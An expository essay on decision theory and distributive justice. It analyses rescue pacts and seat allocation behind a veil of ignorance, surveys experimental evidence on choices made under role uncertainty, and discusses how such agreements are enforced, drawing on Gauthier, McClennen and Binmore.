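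Stefánsson's result depends on the claim that chances can still matter once we know how things turned out. If a hospital has only one kidney and a patient dies without it, he thinks it can still matter whether that patient had the same chance of getting it as everyone else. Many people feel the same about the boat, and would be less troubled by a swimmer who won the seat in a fair lottery than by one who just took it. He accepts that his result could instead be a reason to distrust arguments from the veil of ignorance, since small changes in how one models the people behind the veil lead to different theories of justice. This worry matters less for Ann and Ben, because they face a real draw, and its odds are not a modelling choice.

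### Does ignorance of who one is break expected utility?

All of these calculations except the cautious ones rest on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A. The rationale is that C happens only if A and B do not, so it shouldn't affect your choice between them. It follows that a lottery can never be better than all of its possible prizes. The Nash solution between known roles breaks this rule if read as a group's preference, because it ranks a coin toss for the seat above giving the seat to either person.

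Wei Dai's *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* argues that the axiom is in more serious trouble when the uncertainty is indexical, meaning that it is about where or when one is in the world. Someone who has just divided and hasn't yet opened her eyes has this kind of uncertainty. In the ordinary case, only one of the possible worlds is real, so what happens in one can't affect what happens in another. But different locations in the same world are all real, so what happens at one can affect what happens at another, or change how much an agent cares about it.

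In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works. If exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to, then pressing A or B succeeds half the time, since your copy will reason as you do and press the same button. Pressing C always succeeds, because one of you gets each vaccine.

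Suppose you describe the outcomes from your own point of view, as "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B", and you are indifferent between getting A for certain and getting B for certain. Button C seems to offer an even chance of each, so the independence axiom implies that you should value it the same as either one. But C is plainly better. As Wei Dai explains, "I get vaccine A" has no fixed utility, because its value depends on what the other copy of you gets.

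An obvious answer is to describe the outcomes in more detail. One commenter suggested including who and where you are in the description of each state. The outcome of pressing C is then "I get one vaccine and my copy gets the other", which has a utility of 1 if success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The outcomes of A and B are "we both get A" and "we both get B", and each has an expected utility of ½. Preferring C then no longer violates the axiom. Preferring a coin toss for the seat is also consistent with the axiom if "the swimmer gets the seat after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "the swimmer gets the seat without one". Stefánsson's proposal to value chances handles justice in much the same way.

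If this defence can always save the axiom by redescribing the outcomes, the axiom no longer rules out much, and one needs an independent reason to think that the extra details matter. In the vaccine game, they matter because you care whether the vaccines differ. Wei Dai had anticipated a version of this answer and noticed a further problem. If one describes what happens to both copies, pressing a button has the same consequences whether or not you are the original, so the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision. He concluded that such a probability would need some new, practical meaning within a broader decision theory.

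Another commenter doubted that copying had anything to do with it, and restated the game with two ordinary strangers. They sit in separate rooms, without knowing which room they are in, and each has buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number". They win $100 each if they choose different numbers. Pressing "my room number" is again the obvious choice. This version suggests that the trouble comes from two agents' choices combining to produce one result, rather than from copying. Ann's pact with Ben avoids it because she will have only one of the two roles, and what she gains from a rescue does not depend on what would have happened to her if she had been outside.

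## What people do when their role is not yet fixed

Before the draw, Ann and Ben have reason to agree on rescue in the burning building. Under most of the rules, they also have reason to agree that whoever cannot swim gets the seat in the boat. Since the 1980s, economists, political scientists and psychologists have tested what real people choose in similar positions. Their experiments put people in three different conditions that are easy to confuse.

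When Ann really doesn't know her role, she makes one decision that will bind whoever ends up outside the building, and learns her role only afterward. Even if she is selfish, she chooses rescue, for the same reason she would sign the pact.

Under imagined ignorance, an experimenter asks Ann to suppose that she doesn't know her role. Her answer usually earns or costs her nothing.

Economists also use a procedure called role uncertainty. Ann and Ben each say what they would do if they were outside, and the draw decides whose answer counts. This puts them back in the prisoner's dilemma. If Ann is selfish, she refuses to rescue Ben, because her answer does not change his.

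### Choosing a rule before drawing an income

In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer report 98 experiments with students at three North American universities and one in Warsaw. Groups of five studied four rules for distributing income. One rule raises the lowest income as far as possible, as Rawls recommended. Another maximises the average income, which Harsanyi expected people to choose. The other two also maximise the average, but one guarantees a minimum income and the other limits the gap between the richest and the poorest. Each group discussed the rules, for about 25 minutes on average, and then voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the experimenters picked an income distribution that fitted the chosen rule and gave each member a random place in it. Otherwise they picked a distribution at random.

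Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. All seven failures occurred in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly cut off discussion after five minutes. The North American groups always agreed, even when the experimenters removed every mention of justice from the instructions, or credited each participant with $40 and had the group choose how to distribute losses from it.

Groups of students who chose a principle for distributing income without knowing their own incomes rarely agreed on the one that Rawls or Harsanyi had predicted. In the early experiments, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran with Cheryl Eavey, by far the most popular choice was to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Because no group knew its members' incomes, these results can't show how the same students would have voted if they had known.

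Weidinger, McKee and colleagues ran five online studies with 2,508 participants for *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). Each participant harvested trees in a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and chose a principle for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest. The assistant could help the players who started with the worst fields, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best ones. The researchers compared participants who chose before learning which field they had with participants who chose afterwards. They promised a bonus for every tree but eventually paid everyone the maximum of £1.50. Most participants did not know that the other players were bots.

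In four of the five studies, participants who did not know their field were more likely than informed participants to choose the principle of helping the worst-off, with odds ratios of 9.3, 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5. If half of the informed participants had chosen that principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent of the uninformed participants chose it. The estimate of 9.3 comes from a small first study, and the true value could plausibly be as low as 2.7. The estimates of 2.6 and 2.2 come from the two large preregistered studies, which had almost 900 participants each.

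Someone with an equal chance of getting each field would expect a larger bonus if the assistant collected as many trees as possible, so these participants gave up expected money. They did so even in the study where the researchers told them the other players were bots. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. People may need to read that a rule helps the disadvantaged before ignorance of their own position makes them favour it.

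### Generosity that may not count

The building without a pact has a close counterpart in the dictator game, in which one player decides what both will get. In *The role of role uncertainty in modified dictator games*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel let participants choose a selfish action, a costly action that increased the total payoff, or a costly action that reduced it. When participants knew who would be the dictator, 69 per cent of choices were selfish and about 20 per cent were the costly action that increased the total. When everyone chose as a dictator and learned later whose choice would count, the share of choices that increased the total rose to 64 per cent. The share that reduced it fell from 11 to 1 per cent, according to their 2009 working paper.

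A purely selfish player has no reason to choose differently in the two conditions, because the choice counts only if that player turns out to be the dictator. Some participants may have chosen as if they were also deciding how others would treat them. They may also have found it easier to be generous when they might never have to give any money away.

Mesa-Vázquez, Rodriguez-Lara and Urbano (2021), in *Standard vs random dictator games*, asked 88 students in Seville to divide €10 with another participant at each of eleven probabilities that their choice would count, from certainty to zero, and then selected one decision for payment. The students gave less as their choice became more likely to count. They also gave less when the instructions stated the probability that their choice would count (€3.69 on average) than when the instructions stated the probability that it would not (€4.89).

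When a gift is less likely to count, its expected cost and expected benefit fall by the same proportion. A gift of €4 with an even chance of counting costs the giver €2 in expectation and brings the other person €2, so each euro given up still provides a euro for someone else. But if people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, they can have that pleasure in full at half the expected cost. Mesa-Vázquez and colleagues recommend that researchers avoid role uncertainty when they want to measure generosity. In the burning building example, asking Ann and Ben beforehand what each would do if they were outside would probably overstate how often the one outside would go in.

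### Imagining that you could be anyone

In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Huang, Greene and Bazerman report seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person into its path. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would want for themselves. Pushing would give them a 5 in 6 chance of surviving, against 1 in 6 otherwise. Everyone then judged the ordinary dilemma, and those who had done the exercise were more likely to approve of pushing. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars, and a real decision about which of two charities should receive a donation.

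Imagining an equal chance of being each person affected also makes people calculate probabilities and take other people's perspectives. These activities might change their judgements even if not knowing their role has no effect. An experiment tested this with 735 people, using a dilemma in which a car could save nine pedestrians by sacrificing its passenger. Some participants imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, the same as their chance of being any other person in the dilemma. Others did the same kind of calculation with a 9 in 10 chance. When both groups later judged the original dilemma, the first group was more favourable to saving the pedestrians.

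During an early peak of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States, members of the team tested the method on a decision about who should get a hospital's last ventilator. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. In the first study, 66 per cent of those who had done the exercise found it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53 per cent of those who had not. In a replication with 1,256 participants, the figures were 61 and 53 per cent. These figures exclude people who failed comprehension checks. Those who did the exercise failed more often, but in the replication the difference was about as large when the researchers included everyone.

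The exercise made the most difference among participants aged 60 or over, though there were only 110 of them. About 62 per cent of those who had done it accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with about a third of those who had not. Answers still varied with age when participants imagined an even chance of being either patient. Asked what they would want for themselves under those odds, 83 per cent of the youngest group chose the 25-year-old, but only 62 per cent of the oldest group did.

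Imagined ignorance doesn't always bring people closer. Michael Kurschilgen ran an experiment in which only some participants stated their moral views behind a veil of ignorance. The summary in UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* ("moral awareness polarises fairness judgements") reports that the veil made people less selfish but divided them more sharply along the fairness ideals they already held. Telling them what their peers had chosen didn't reduce the polarisation. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups may have agreed so often partly because they could talk until they reached a compromise.

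### Insurance or fairness?

A person who protects the worst-off behind a veil of ignorance may be insuring herself, or she may care how others fare. In *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, Kariv and Zame (2008) prove that, under certain assumptions, her attitude to risk and her concern for others together determine what she will choose. The key step in the proof replaces each division of income with its "selfish equivalent", the amount she would find just as good if everyone else got nothing.

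Suppose Ann can choose between a coin toss that gives €100 to either her or another person and nothing to the other, and a rule that gives each of them €40. She values €100 for the other person alone as much as €20 for herself alone, and €40 each as much as €55 for herself alone. Behind the veil, she is therefore choosing between an even chance of €100 or €20 and a certain €55. If she is neutral about risk, she takes the coin toss, which is worth €60 on average. If she is sufficiently cautious, she takes the equal split. If she were entirely selfish, she would count only the money she received, and her choice would be between an even chance of €100 or nothing and a certain €40.

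The theorem requires that every division have a selfish equivalent. This fails if Ann is so altruistic that no sum for herself alone could be as good as €40 each, or so spiteful that some divisions are worse for her than everyone getting nothing. The theorem also requires a weak form of independence, under which replacing every possible outcome of a lottery with one at least as good gives a lottery at least as good as the original. Someone who values chances themselves, as Stefánsson proposes, can violate this condition.

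Kariv and Zame conclude that moral preferences have no special claim to rationality. If attitudes to risk and to other people are matters of taste, so are the choices people make behind the veil. But the theorem is reassuring for pacts. Kariv and Zame note that if the numbers represent utilities rather than income, the numbers already include whatever concern a person has for others. In that case, Ann's choice of a rule for the boat is an ordinary choice under risk.

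Kariv and Zame (2009), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, tested the prediction with students at UCLA and Yale Law School, who divided tokens between two accounts in three settings: pure risk, giving to another person, and a veil of ignorance. People who gave nothing to the other person should have made the same choices under pure risk and behind the veil. Many did, but a substantial number did not. Choices behind the veil ranged from utilitarian to Rawlsian.

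Other experiments differ on how much of the effect is insurance. Frignani and Ponti (2012), in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, found that risk aversion alone could explain choices in their dictator games. Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated insurance from concern for equality and found that men preferred more equal divisions mostly as insurance, while women also cared about equality itself. Only a minority of Hörisch's participants maximised the lowest payoff.

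*Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) pairs an investment decision with a decision about how to distribute wealth. Each option gives the participant the same chances of the same personal wealth in both decisions, so any difference between their two choices must come from concern about other people. An earlier version of the paper identifies three groups of people: those who favour equality, those who favour total wealth, and those who care about neither. These preferences were independent of attitudes to risk. If the preferences of the first two groups roughly cancel out in an average, that could help explain why risk aversion alone sometimes seems enough to account for people's choices.

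Weidinger and colleagues also found that attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil in their first study, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2 per cent. But participants mentioned fairness when giving their reasons after they had chosen, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off is likely to describe the choice as fair even if they made it for another reason.

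### What the evidence favours for the boat

The evidence favours giving the seat to the person who cannot swim, although none of these experiments let people choose a weighted lottery for a single seat. The closest match is the ventilator study, in which the younger patient stood to gain 55 years of life and the older one 15. In the replication, 77 per cent of participants wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator when they imagined even odds of being either. Their only alternative was to serve whoever had arrived first, so they could not choose a coin toss. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey without a veil or a role draw, reports that an overwhelming majority would send a lifeboat to five people rather than one, a case in which some egalitarian philosophers recommend tossing a coin. That is evidence against ignoring how much good a rescue does, though it concerns the number of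 people saved rather than how much one person needs a seat.

The most popular rule in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups depends on where one puts the zero point. With the boat's original numbers, guaranteeing each role an expected utility of at least f limits the non-swimmer's chance of the seat to

p = 1 − f/20

A minimum of 5 gives p = 3/4, a minimum of 10 gives the coin toss, and the highest possible minimum, about 16.7, gives p = 1/6. So the rule's popularity doesn't determine p unless we know what minimum people want. But if a cold swim is worth 80 and drowning 0, the swimmer gets at least 80 even without the seat. The non-swimmer can then have the seat every time under any minimum up to 80, which also gives the highest average.

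Participants in Weidinger and colleagues' study had to choose between helping the worst-off and producing the largest total. In the boat, giving the seat to the non-swimmer achieves both aims, because the non-swimmer is in the greatest danger and gains the most from it.

### After people learn their roles

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stand by their choice. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new random field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. When the old principle had helped participants but would no longer do so, those who had originally chosen behind the veil were more likely to repeat their choice in the first three studies, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3. The difference was not significant in the study with openly identified bots or the one with neutral labels.

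The effect was concentrated among people who had chosen to help the worst-off. In the second study, 66 per cent of people who made this choice behind the veil repeated it after moving to a better field, compared with 30 per cent of those who made it knowing their original field. Among people who had chosen the largest total and then moved to a worse field, the corresponding figures were only 29 and 33 per cent.

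Part of the gap between 66 and 30 per cent may reflect differences between the people who made the choice rather than any lasting effect of ignorance. The informed participants in this comparison knew they had a poor field when they chose to help people with poor fields, so many were probably just helping themselves. Participants behind the veil did not know which field they would get, and more of them may have cared about the worst-off from the start. The second round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by repeating their choice. Even so, about a third of the people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off abandoned that choice once they had a better field.

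## Keeping the agreement after roles are known

Ann and Ben have signed the rescue pact, and the draw has put Ben in the fire. Ann is outside, and going in will lower her payoff by 10. If she cares only about her own payoff, and nothing else depends on what she does, she will stay outside. If Ben had foreseen this, he would have known her promise was worthless. To rely on it, he needs a reason to think that breaking it would also lower her payoff, or that she doesn't decide this way.

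### Penalties

The simplest solution is a third party who punishes whoever breaks the pact. If staying outside brings a penalty of P, Ann compares −10 with −P and goes in whenever P is above 10. The swimmer in the boat, who has to give up a seat worth 20, needs a penalty above 20. The penalty only has to exceed what the helper loses by helping, so a modest one can secure a rescue worth 100. If the threat works, the third party never has to impose the penalty, and the pact is still worth 45 to each agent before the draw.

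The enforcer has to know that the pact exists, who was outside, and whether that person went in. If it catches only half of those who break the pact, the penalty must be above 20. If it catches 90 per cent of them but also punishes 10 per cent of genuine rescuers, because nobody saw them in the smoke, going in lowers Ann's chance of a penalty by 80 percentage points, so the penalty must be above 12.5. At a penalty of 12.5, each rescuer expects to lose 1.25 to mistaken punishment, which reduces the pact's value before the draw to about 44.4.

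The agreement about the boat may be harder to enforce, because an enforcer can see who is in the seat but perhaps not who can swim, and a swimmer can pretend to be unable to. The enforcer could still enforce a coin toss that everyone watches, but before roles are drawn, a toss is worth only 30 to each agent, compared with 50 for giving the seat to the non-swimmer.

*Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment* (Charness and Genicot, 2008) describes a field experiment in Zimbabwe on how enforcement affects risk sharing. Abigail Barr and Genicot let villagers form groups to share the proceeds of gambles. In some villages, members had to split the proceeds equally. In others, they could keep their own winnings, and the experimenters would not directly tell the rest of the group. Where members had to split equally, more people joined, the groups were larger, and people took more risks.

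### When there will be another fire

Now suppose there is no enforcer, but Ann and Ben face one fire after another, with a new and fair draw each time. The fires must injure people rather than kill them, so that both agents are around for the next one. The discount factor d is what a unit of utility in the next round is worth today. It can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be no next round. Ann and Ben rescue each other until one of them refuses, after which neither rescues the other again.

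As before, a rescue gives the trapped agent b and costs the rescuer c, so each future round of the pact is worth (b − c)/2. An agent who stays outside saves c today and loses that amount in every later round. The total loss is

d · (b − c)/2 + d² · (b − c)/2 + … = d/(1 − d) · (b − c)/2

Ann goes in if this is at least c. Multiplying both sides by 2(1 − d) gives 2c(1 − d) ≤ d(b − c), which simplifies to

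d ≥ 2c/(b + c)

With a benefit of 100 and a cost of 10, d must be at least 2/11, or about 0.18. If Ann values future rounds as much as the present one, she will go in when the chance of another fire with the same partner is at least about 18 per cent. With a cost of 90, d must be at least about 0.95, because each future round is then worth only 5.

If the draw is not fair, the agent who is less likely to need help is the one more likely to break the pact. When Ann's chance of being trapped in each round is q, her condition becomes

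d ≥ c/(q(b + c))

At q = 1/5, Ann needs a discount factor of about 0.45, while Ben needs only 0.11. Ann's threshold reaches 1 when q falls to 1/11, the same value at which she would no longer sign.

Penalties and future rescues can also work together. If Ann loses 90 by making a rescue, a penalty of 50 alone is too small to make her go in, but it lowers the discount factor she needs from 0.95 to 0.89.

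Repetition doesn't help if everyone knows which fire will be the last. Nobody goes in at the last one, so nobody loses a future rescue by refusing at the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier fire. Repetition also doesn't guarantee a pact when the ending is uncertain. If Ben will never rescue Ann, she gains nothing by rescuing him, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to refuse, however patient they are.

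### Mutual insurance without contracts

Households in many farming villages have a similar problem. They help each other after bad harvests, but no court will make a lucky household help an unlucky one. *Reciprocity without Commitment* (Coate and Ravallion, 1993) works out the best arrangement that two self-interested households can sustain in a repeated game when nobody can enforce a contract. *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) shows that under the best arrangement, people eventually share their risks completely if they are patient enough, but never do if they are less patient.

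Sharing income usually takes more patience than rescuing someone from a fire. The giver loses as much money as the receiver gains, so the arrangement is worthwhile only because money matters more to someone who has little of it. In an example from *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002), two households each have a 10 per cent chance of losing half their income in any period. An extra unit of income is worth twice as much to a household that has just had such a loss as to one that has not.

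Suppose that a household gives only when only the other has had a loss, and that nobody repays anything. A household that makes a small gift gives up 1 today. In each later round, it has a 9 per cent chance of receiving a gift worth 2 and a 9 per cent chance of having to give up 1 again, for an expected gain of 0.09. These later gains make up for the 1 given up today only if d is at least 1/1.09, or about 0.92.

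Ligon and colleagues found that the households can do better if gifts are partly loans. The household that received help pays some of it back whenever the two have equal incomes, until one household alone has a new loss. The old debt then lapses, whichever household owed it, and the arrangement starts again. The prospect of repayment gives today's lucky household a further reason to help, and some insurance becomes possible once d is above 0.855. Above 0.965, the households eventually insure each other fully.

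Ligon and colleagues also address a weakness in the threat to stop helping forever. The households may not believe it, because after a breach both would be better off forgetting what happened and starting again. They can instead keep sharing risk but give the offender the worst terms it would still accept. The other household then has the best terms it can get, so it has no reason to renegotiate. *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) studies another danger, which arises with more than two households. Several members may leave together and insure one another, so an agreement may fail even if no single household would break it.

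Ligon and colleagues tested their theory on six years of data on 106 households in three villages in southern India. Their version with loans predicted consumption better than a model of full insurance. Its predictions had correlations of 0.73, 0.62 and 0.76 with actual consumption in the three villages, compared with 0.60, 0.57 and 0.69 for full insurance. A simpler version without loans did almost as well.

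Ligon and colleagues also measured how much a household's consumption changed with its income. When a household's share of the village's income rose or fell, its share of consumption moved in the same direction, by about 28 per cent as much in one village, 12 per cent in another and 13 per cent in the third. With full insurance, its share of consumption would not have moved. Their model, fitted to changes in consumption, predicted movements of about 12.5, 12.5 and 13 per cent, which is very close in the second and third villages but less than half the observed figure in the first.

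The data don't clearly show why these households keep their word. The version of the model fitted to changes in consumption implies that losing future insurance is almost the only penalty they fear, but it predicts more inequality than there was. When Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to levels of consumption instead, it implied that breaking an agreement brought other penalties, equivalent to losing between 12 and 21 per cent of consumption in every period. They also left out saving, which makes a household less dependent on its neighbours, although recorded income in one village was at times nearly three times consumption.

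### An experiment with uncertain endings

Charness and Genicot tested the same theory in a laboratory at UCLA, where they could control how long each relationship was likely to last. They put 94 participants in anonymous pairs. In each round, a random draw gave one member of the pair 200 units, worth nearly $12, on top of a fixed income, and each could then give money to the other. After each round, the chance that all the pairs would end was 20 per cent in some sessions and 10 per cent in others. Only one round, chosen at random afterwards, counted for payment, so participants couldn't rely on good and bad rounds averaging out.

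Participants who had received the 200 units gave away an average of 23.71 when the chance of another round was 80 per cent, and 49.49 when it was 90 per cent. Gifts were higher in each of the three 90 per cent sessions than in any of the three 80 per cent sessions, which would happen by chance only one time in twenty. More cautious participants gave more, as one would expect if they were giving as a form of insurance. People also gave more to partners who had been generous in the first round.

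Charness and Genicot compared these gifts with the largest ones that self-interested players could sustain. For the more cautious participants with equal fixed incomes, the calculated maximum was 12 units at the lower chance of continuing and 100 at the higher one, while the median gifts were 20 and 70. For less cautious participants, the maximums were 0 and 31, and the medians were 15 and 20. So the chance of continuing affected gifts less than the theory predicts, and some people gave even when they had no selfish reason to. Generosity could explain those gifts, but not why the average doubled when the partnership was likely to last longer.

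The theory implies that pairs with unequal fixed incomes should generally share more than equal pairs, but they shared less, with average gifts of 34.24 compared with 47.50. Charness and Genicot suggest that people with equal incomes may find it easier to identify with each other or to agree on what a fair gift is.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

If there will never be another fire and nobody will find out what Ann did, neither penalties nor repetition can make her go in. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even a purely self-interested agent could have reason to keep her word. A "straightforward maximiser" always chooses the act that serves her best at the time. A "constrained maximiser" keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when breaking them would benefit her more. If others can tell the two apart, they will make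 agreements only with constrained maximisers, so a self-interested agent does better by being one.

How well do they have to tell them apart? Suppose Ben always signs with a constrained maximiser, and detects a straightforward one with probability t. A constrained Ann then expects 45. A straightforward Ann gets nothing if Ben detects her, but otherwise expects 50. Being constrained is better if

45 > 50(1 − t)

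which holds when t is above 10 per cent. In general t has to be above c/b, so if a rescue costs 90, Ben has to detect more than 90 per cent of people who would break the pact.

Unlike Rawls's agents, Gauthier's know who they are when they choose. They bargain on the basis of their talents and resources, but may not count advantages they gained by making the other party worse off. Ann and Ben could still make the rescue pact, because Ann can know everything about herself without knowing how the draw will turn out. But if they first meet after learning which of them can swim, they will get a different deal for the boat. Gauthier's solution minimizes the largest concession anyone makes, measured as a share of what that person could have gained. If the non-swimmer gets the seat with probability p, the non-swimmer concedes 1 − p and the swimmer concedes p. The larger concession is smallest when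 p = 1/2, so they toss a coin, as they would under the Nash solution.

The main objection is that having a disposition can benefit someone even when acting on it is irrational. Parfit imagined a man whose house is being robbed. The robber threatens to hurt the man's children unless he opens the safe, so the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. In the same way, Ann may have been wise to become someone who keeps promises, but going into the fire still leaves her 10 worse off than staying outside. On this view, a rational agent would, if she could, drop the disposition as soon as it made her worse off.

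One reply is that an agent who could drop her commitment so easily was never really committed, and someone who judged her accurately would have refused to sign. That seems true, but Parfit could accept it. He can agree that people who keep their word do better overall and still deny that keeping it is always rational. This may not matter much to Ben, who needs Ann to come in whether or not that is rational. It matters more to Ann if she stops outside the door to think about it, because her conclusion may determine what she does.

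In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier later suggested a different test: it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The test works for an ordinary exchange of favours. If Ben has already helped Ann with her harvest, she can help with his and still be better off than if they had never agreed. But the test fails for the agent outside the burning building. She has received nothing, and going in would leave her with −10, whereas without the pact she would have had 0. By this test it is not rational for her to go in, even though she expected to gain from the pact when she signed it.

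Gauthier's theory also covers people who never met to make an agreement, based on what they would have agreed to in an ideal bargain. It is harder to see why a hypothetical agreement should bind a self-interested agent, since she would have agreed to different things in different imaginary negotiations. Ann actually signed an agreement, but an agent who makes updateless choices, following the policy that looked best before she learned her role, would go in even if she had not signed one.

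### McClennen's resolute chooser

Edward McClennen treated the problem as one within a single person, proposing that an agent can reach "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves" (quoted in Jaffray, 2013, *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*). A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if she would choose differently when looking only at what lies ahead. A sophisticated chooser predicts what her later selves will want and picks the best plan that they will follow even without a cooperative arrangement.

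Jaffray uses an urn example to show how sophistication can backfire. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes ambiguity, so she would rather bet on red than on black or on yellow. She can take a bet now that pays 1 for certain, plus 100 if a coin lands heads and the ball drawn is black, or the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. Her chance of winning the 100 is exactly one in three, whatever the mix of colours. Or she can wait until the coin lands and then choose between two options. One pays 100 if the ball is red. The other pays 2 for certain, plus 100 if the ball is black after heads or yellow after tails.

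If she waits, she will want to bet on red whichever way the coin lands, because she knows the odds for red. She foresees this, and since a bet on red lacks the extra 1, she takes the first bet. But if she had waited and then bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, she would have won the 100 in the same cases and had 2 for certain instead of 1. A resolute agent makes this plan and sticks to it, even though she would rather bet on red once she has seen the coin.

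Jaffray asks why a decision maker's later selves should cooperate, since in game theory they have a stable way of not cooperating. He answers that they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. He also finds that a little cooperation may not be enough, because even if each self rules out every decision that belongs only to bad plans, the selves can still end up with a plan that is worse than some other plan whatever happens.

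A later self has a better reason to cooperate in the urn case than in the fire case. In the urn case, if the selves don't cooperate, the agent ends up with less than she could have had, however the coin and the ball turn out. In the fire case, once Ben has signed, "sign and stay outside" is never worse for Ann than "sign and go in", and it is better whenever she is the one outside. The case for being resolute depends on whether Ben could predict what she would do. If he could, signing and staying outside was never available to her, and she had to choose between a pact she would keep, worth 45, and no pact. People can predict each other only partly, and programs that can read each other's code may come closer. If Ben could not predict her, a resolute Ann gives up 10 for a benefit she could have had anyway.

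### Asking for another draw

In *Natural Justice* (2005) and earlier books, the economist Ken Binmore doubted that an agreement made behind a veil of ignorance could bind anyone. A society has no outside enforcer, so its members will keep only to arrangements that are equilibria of the game they are playing. Anyone who does badly under an arrangement can also go back behind the veil and ask for everyone's role to be drawn again. Binmore argued that an agreement is stable only if nobody would want a new draw once they knew their role.

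This rules out giving the seat to the non-swimmer every time. If the non-swimmer gets it with probability p, a fresh draw is worth 10 + 40p to each agent. The swimmer, who expects 20(1 − p), won't ask for one as long as

20(1 − p) ≥ 10 + 40p, so p ≤ 1/6

The non-swimmer, who expects 100p, won't ask for one as long as

100p ≥ 10 + 40p, so p ≥ 1/6

Only p = 1/6 satisfies both. Without enforcement, equal expected utilities replace Harsanyi's answer. This is close to Rawls's answer, but Binmore reached it without assuming that people behind the veil are unusually cautious. If a cold swim is worth 80 and drowning 0, the same reasoning gives p = 5/6.

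The rescue pact does worse. Let r be the chance that the outsider goes in. With the original numbers, the trapped agent expects 100r and the outsider expects −10r. These are equal only if r = 0, so a pact with any chance of rescue is unstable. If death is instead worth 0 and an ordinary day 100, the trapped agent still expects 100r, but the outsider expects 100 − 10r. These are equal at r = 10/11, which is the stable value.

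Someone who loses the lottery for the seat has the same reason to ask for another lottery as they did to ask for another role. The value 1/6 is therefore most plausible when there are many crossings and the non-swimmer gets the seat on one in every six.

Binmore's argument is strongest when the draw is imaginary. If the swimmer could always swim, it is hard to see why he should accept the result of a coin toss that never took place. After a real draw, someone who asks to draw again looks more like a gambler who has lost a bet and wants his money back. Binmore could answer that a bet, too, holds only if something makes the loser pay. But the winner doesn't have to agree to a new draw, and Binmore has to explain why everyone would honour one person's request for it.

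Whether roles are permanent also matters. Suppose Ann and Ben make many crossings, with a new draw before each. If the pact ever breaks down, whoever can swim will take the seat on every later crossing. The pact is worth 50 to each agent per crossing, and its breakdown would leave each with 10. A swimmer who takes the seat gains 20 today but loses 40 on every later crossing, so the need rule is self-enforcing if d is at least 1/3. If a single draw makes Ann the swimmer for life, the need rule gives her nothing on any crossing, so she has no reason to keep to it, however patient she is. Binmore was writing about social contracts, in which people's positions often last for most of their lives.

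### Selves who do not trust each other

McClennen's solution requires an agent's successive selves to expect one another to cooperate. They can fail to do so even if they all want the same thing. Suppose that each day's self chooses an act worth 0, 1 or 2 to the whole person, and that every self wants to maximise the total, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per day. Each self expects its successors to choose 1 as long as every earlier self has done so, and to choose 0 from then on if any self chooses something else.

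Choosing 1 is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while choosing 2 is worth 2 today and nothing afterwards. Every self chooses 1 because the person's later selves would respond to a 2 by leaving her with nothing, and every self is right about what the others will do. The person gets 10 when she could have had 20.

This threat should not survive much thought. If a self did choose 2, the next one would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment. Let w be the least that the selves could get from some point on if each chose its best act whatever had happened before. The self at that point can always take 2 today, and the future will be worth at least w from tomorrow, so

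w ≥ 2 + 0.9w, and therefore w ≥ 20

Selves who reason this way, and know that the others do too, will choose 2 every day. The bad pattern lasts only if each self believes that its successors would rather punish a lapse than move on from it.

Distrust is harder to correct when it keeps people from testing it. Suppose Ann believes she would lose her nerve outside a burning building. She is honest, so she doesn't sign the pact, and she never finds out whether she would have gone in. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, because her belief fits everything she observes, even if it is false.

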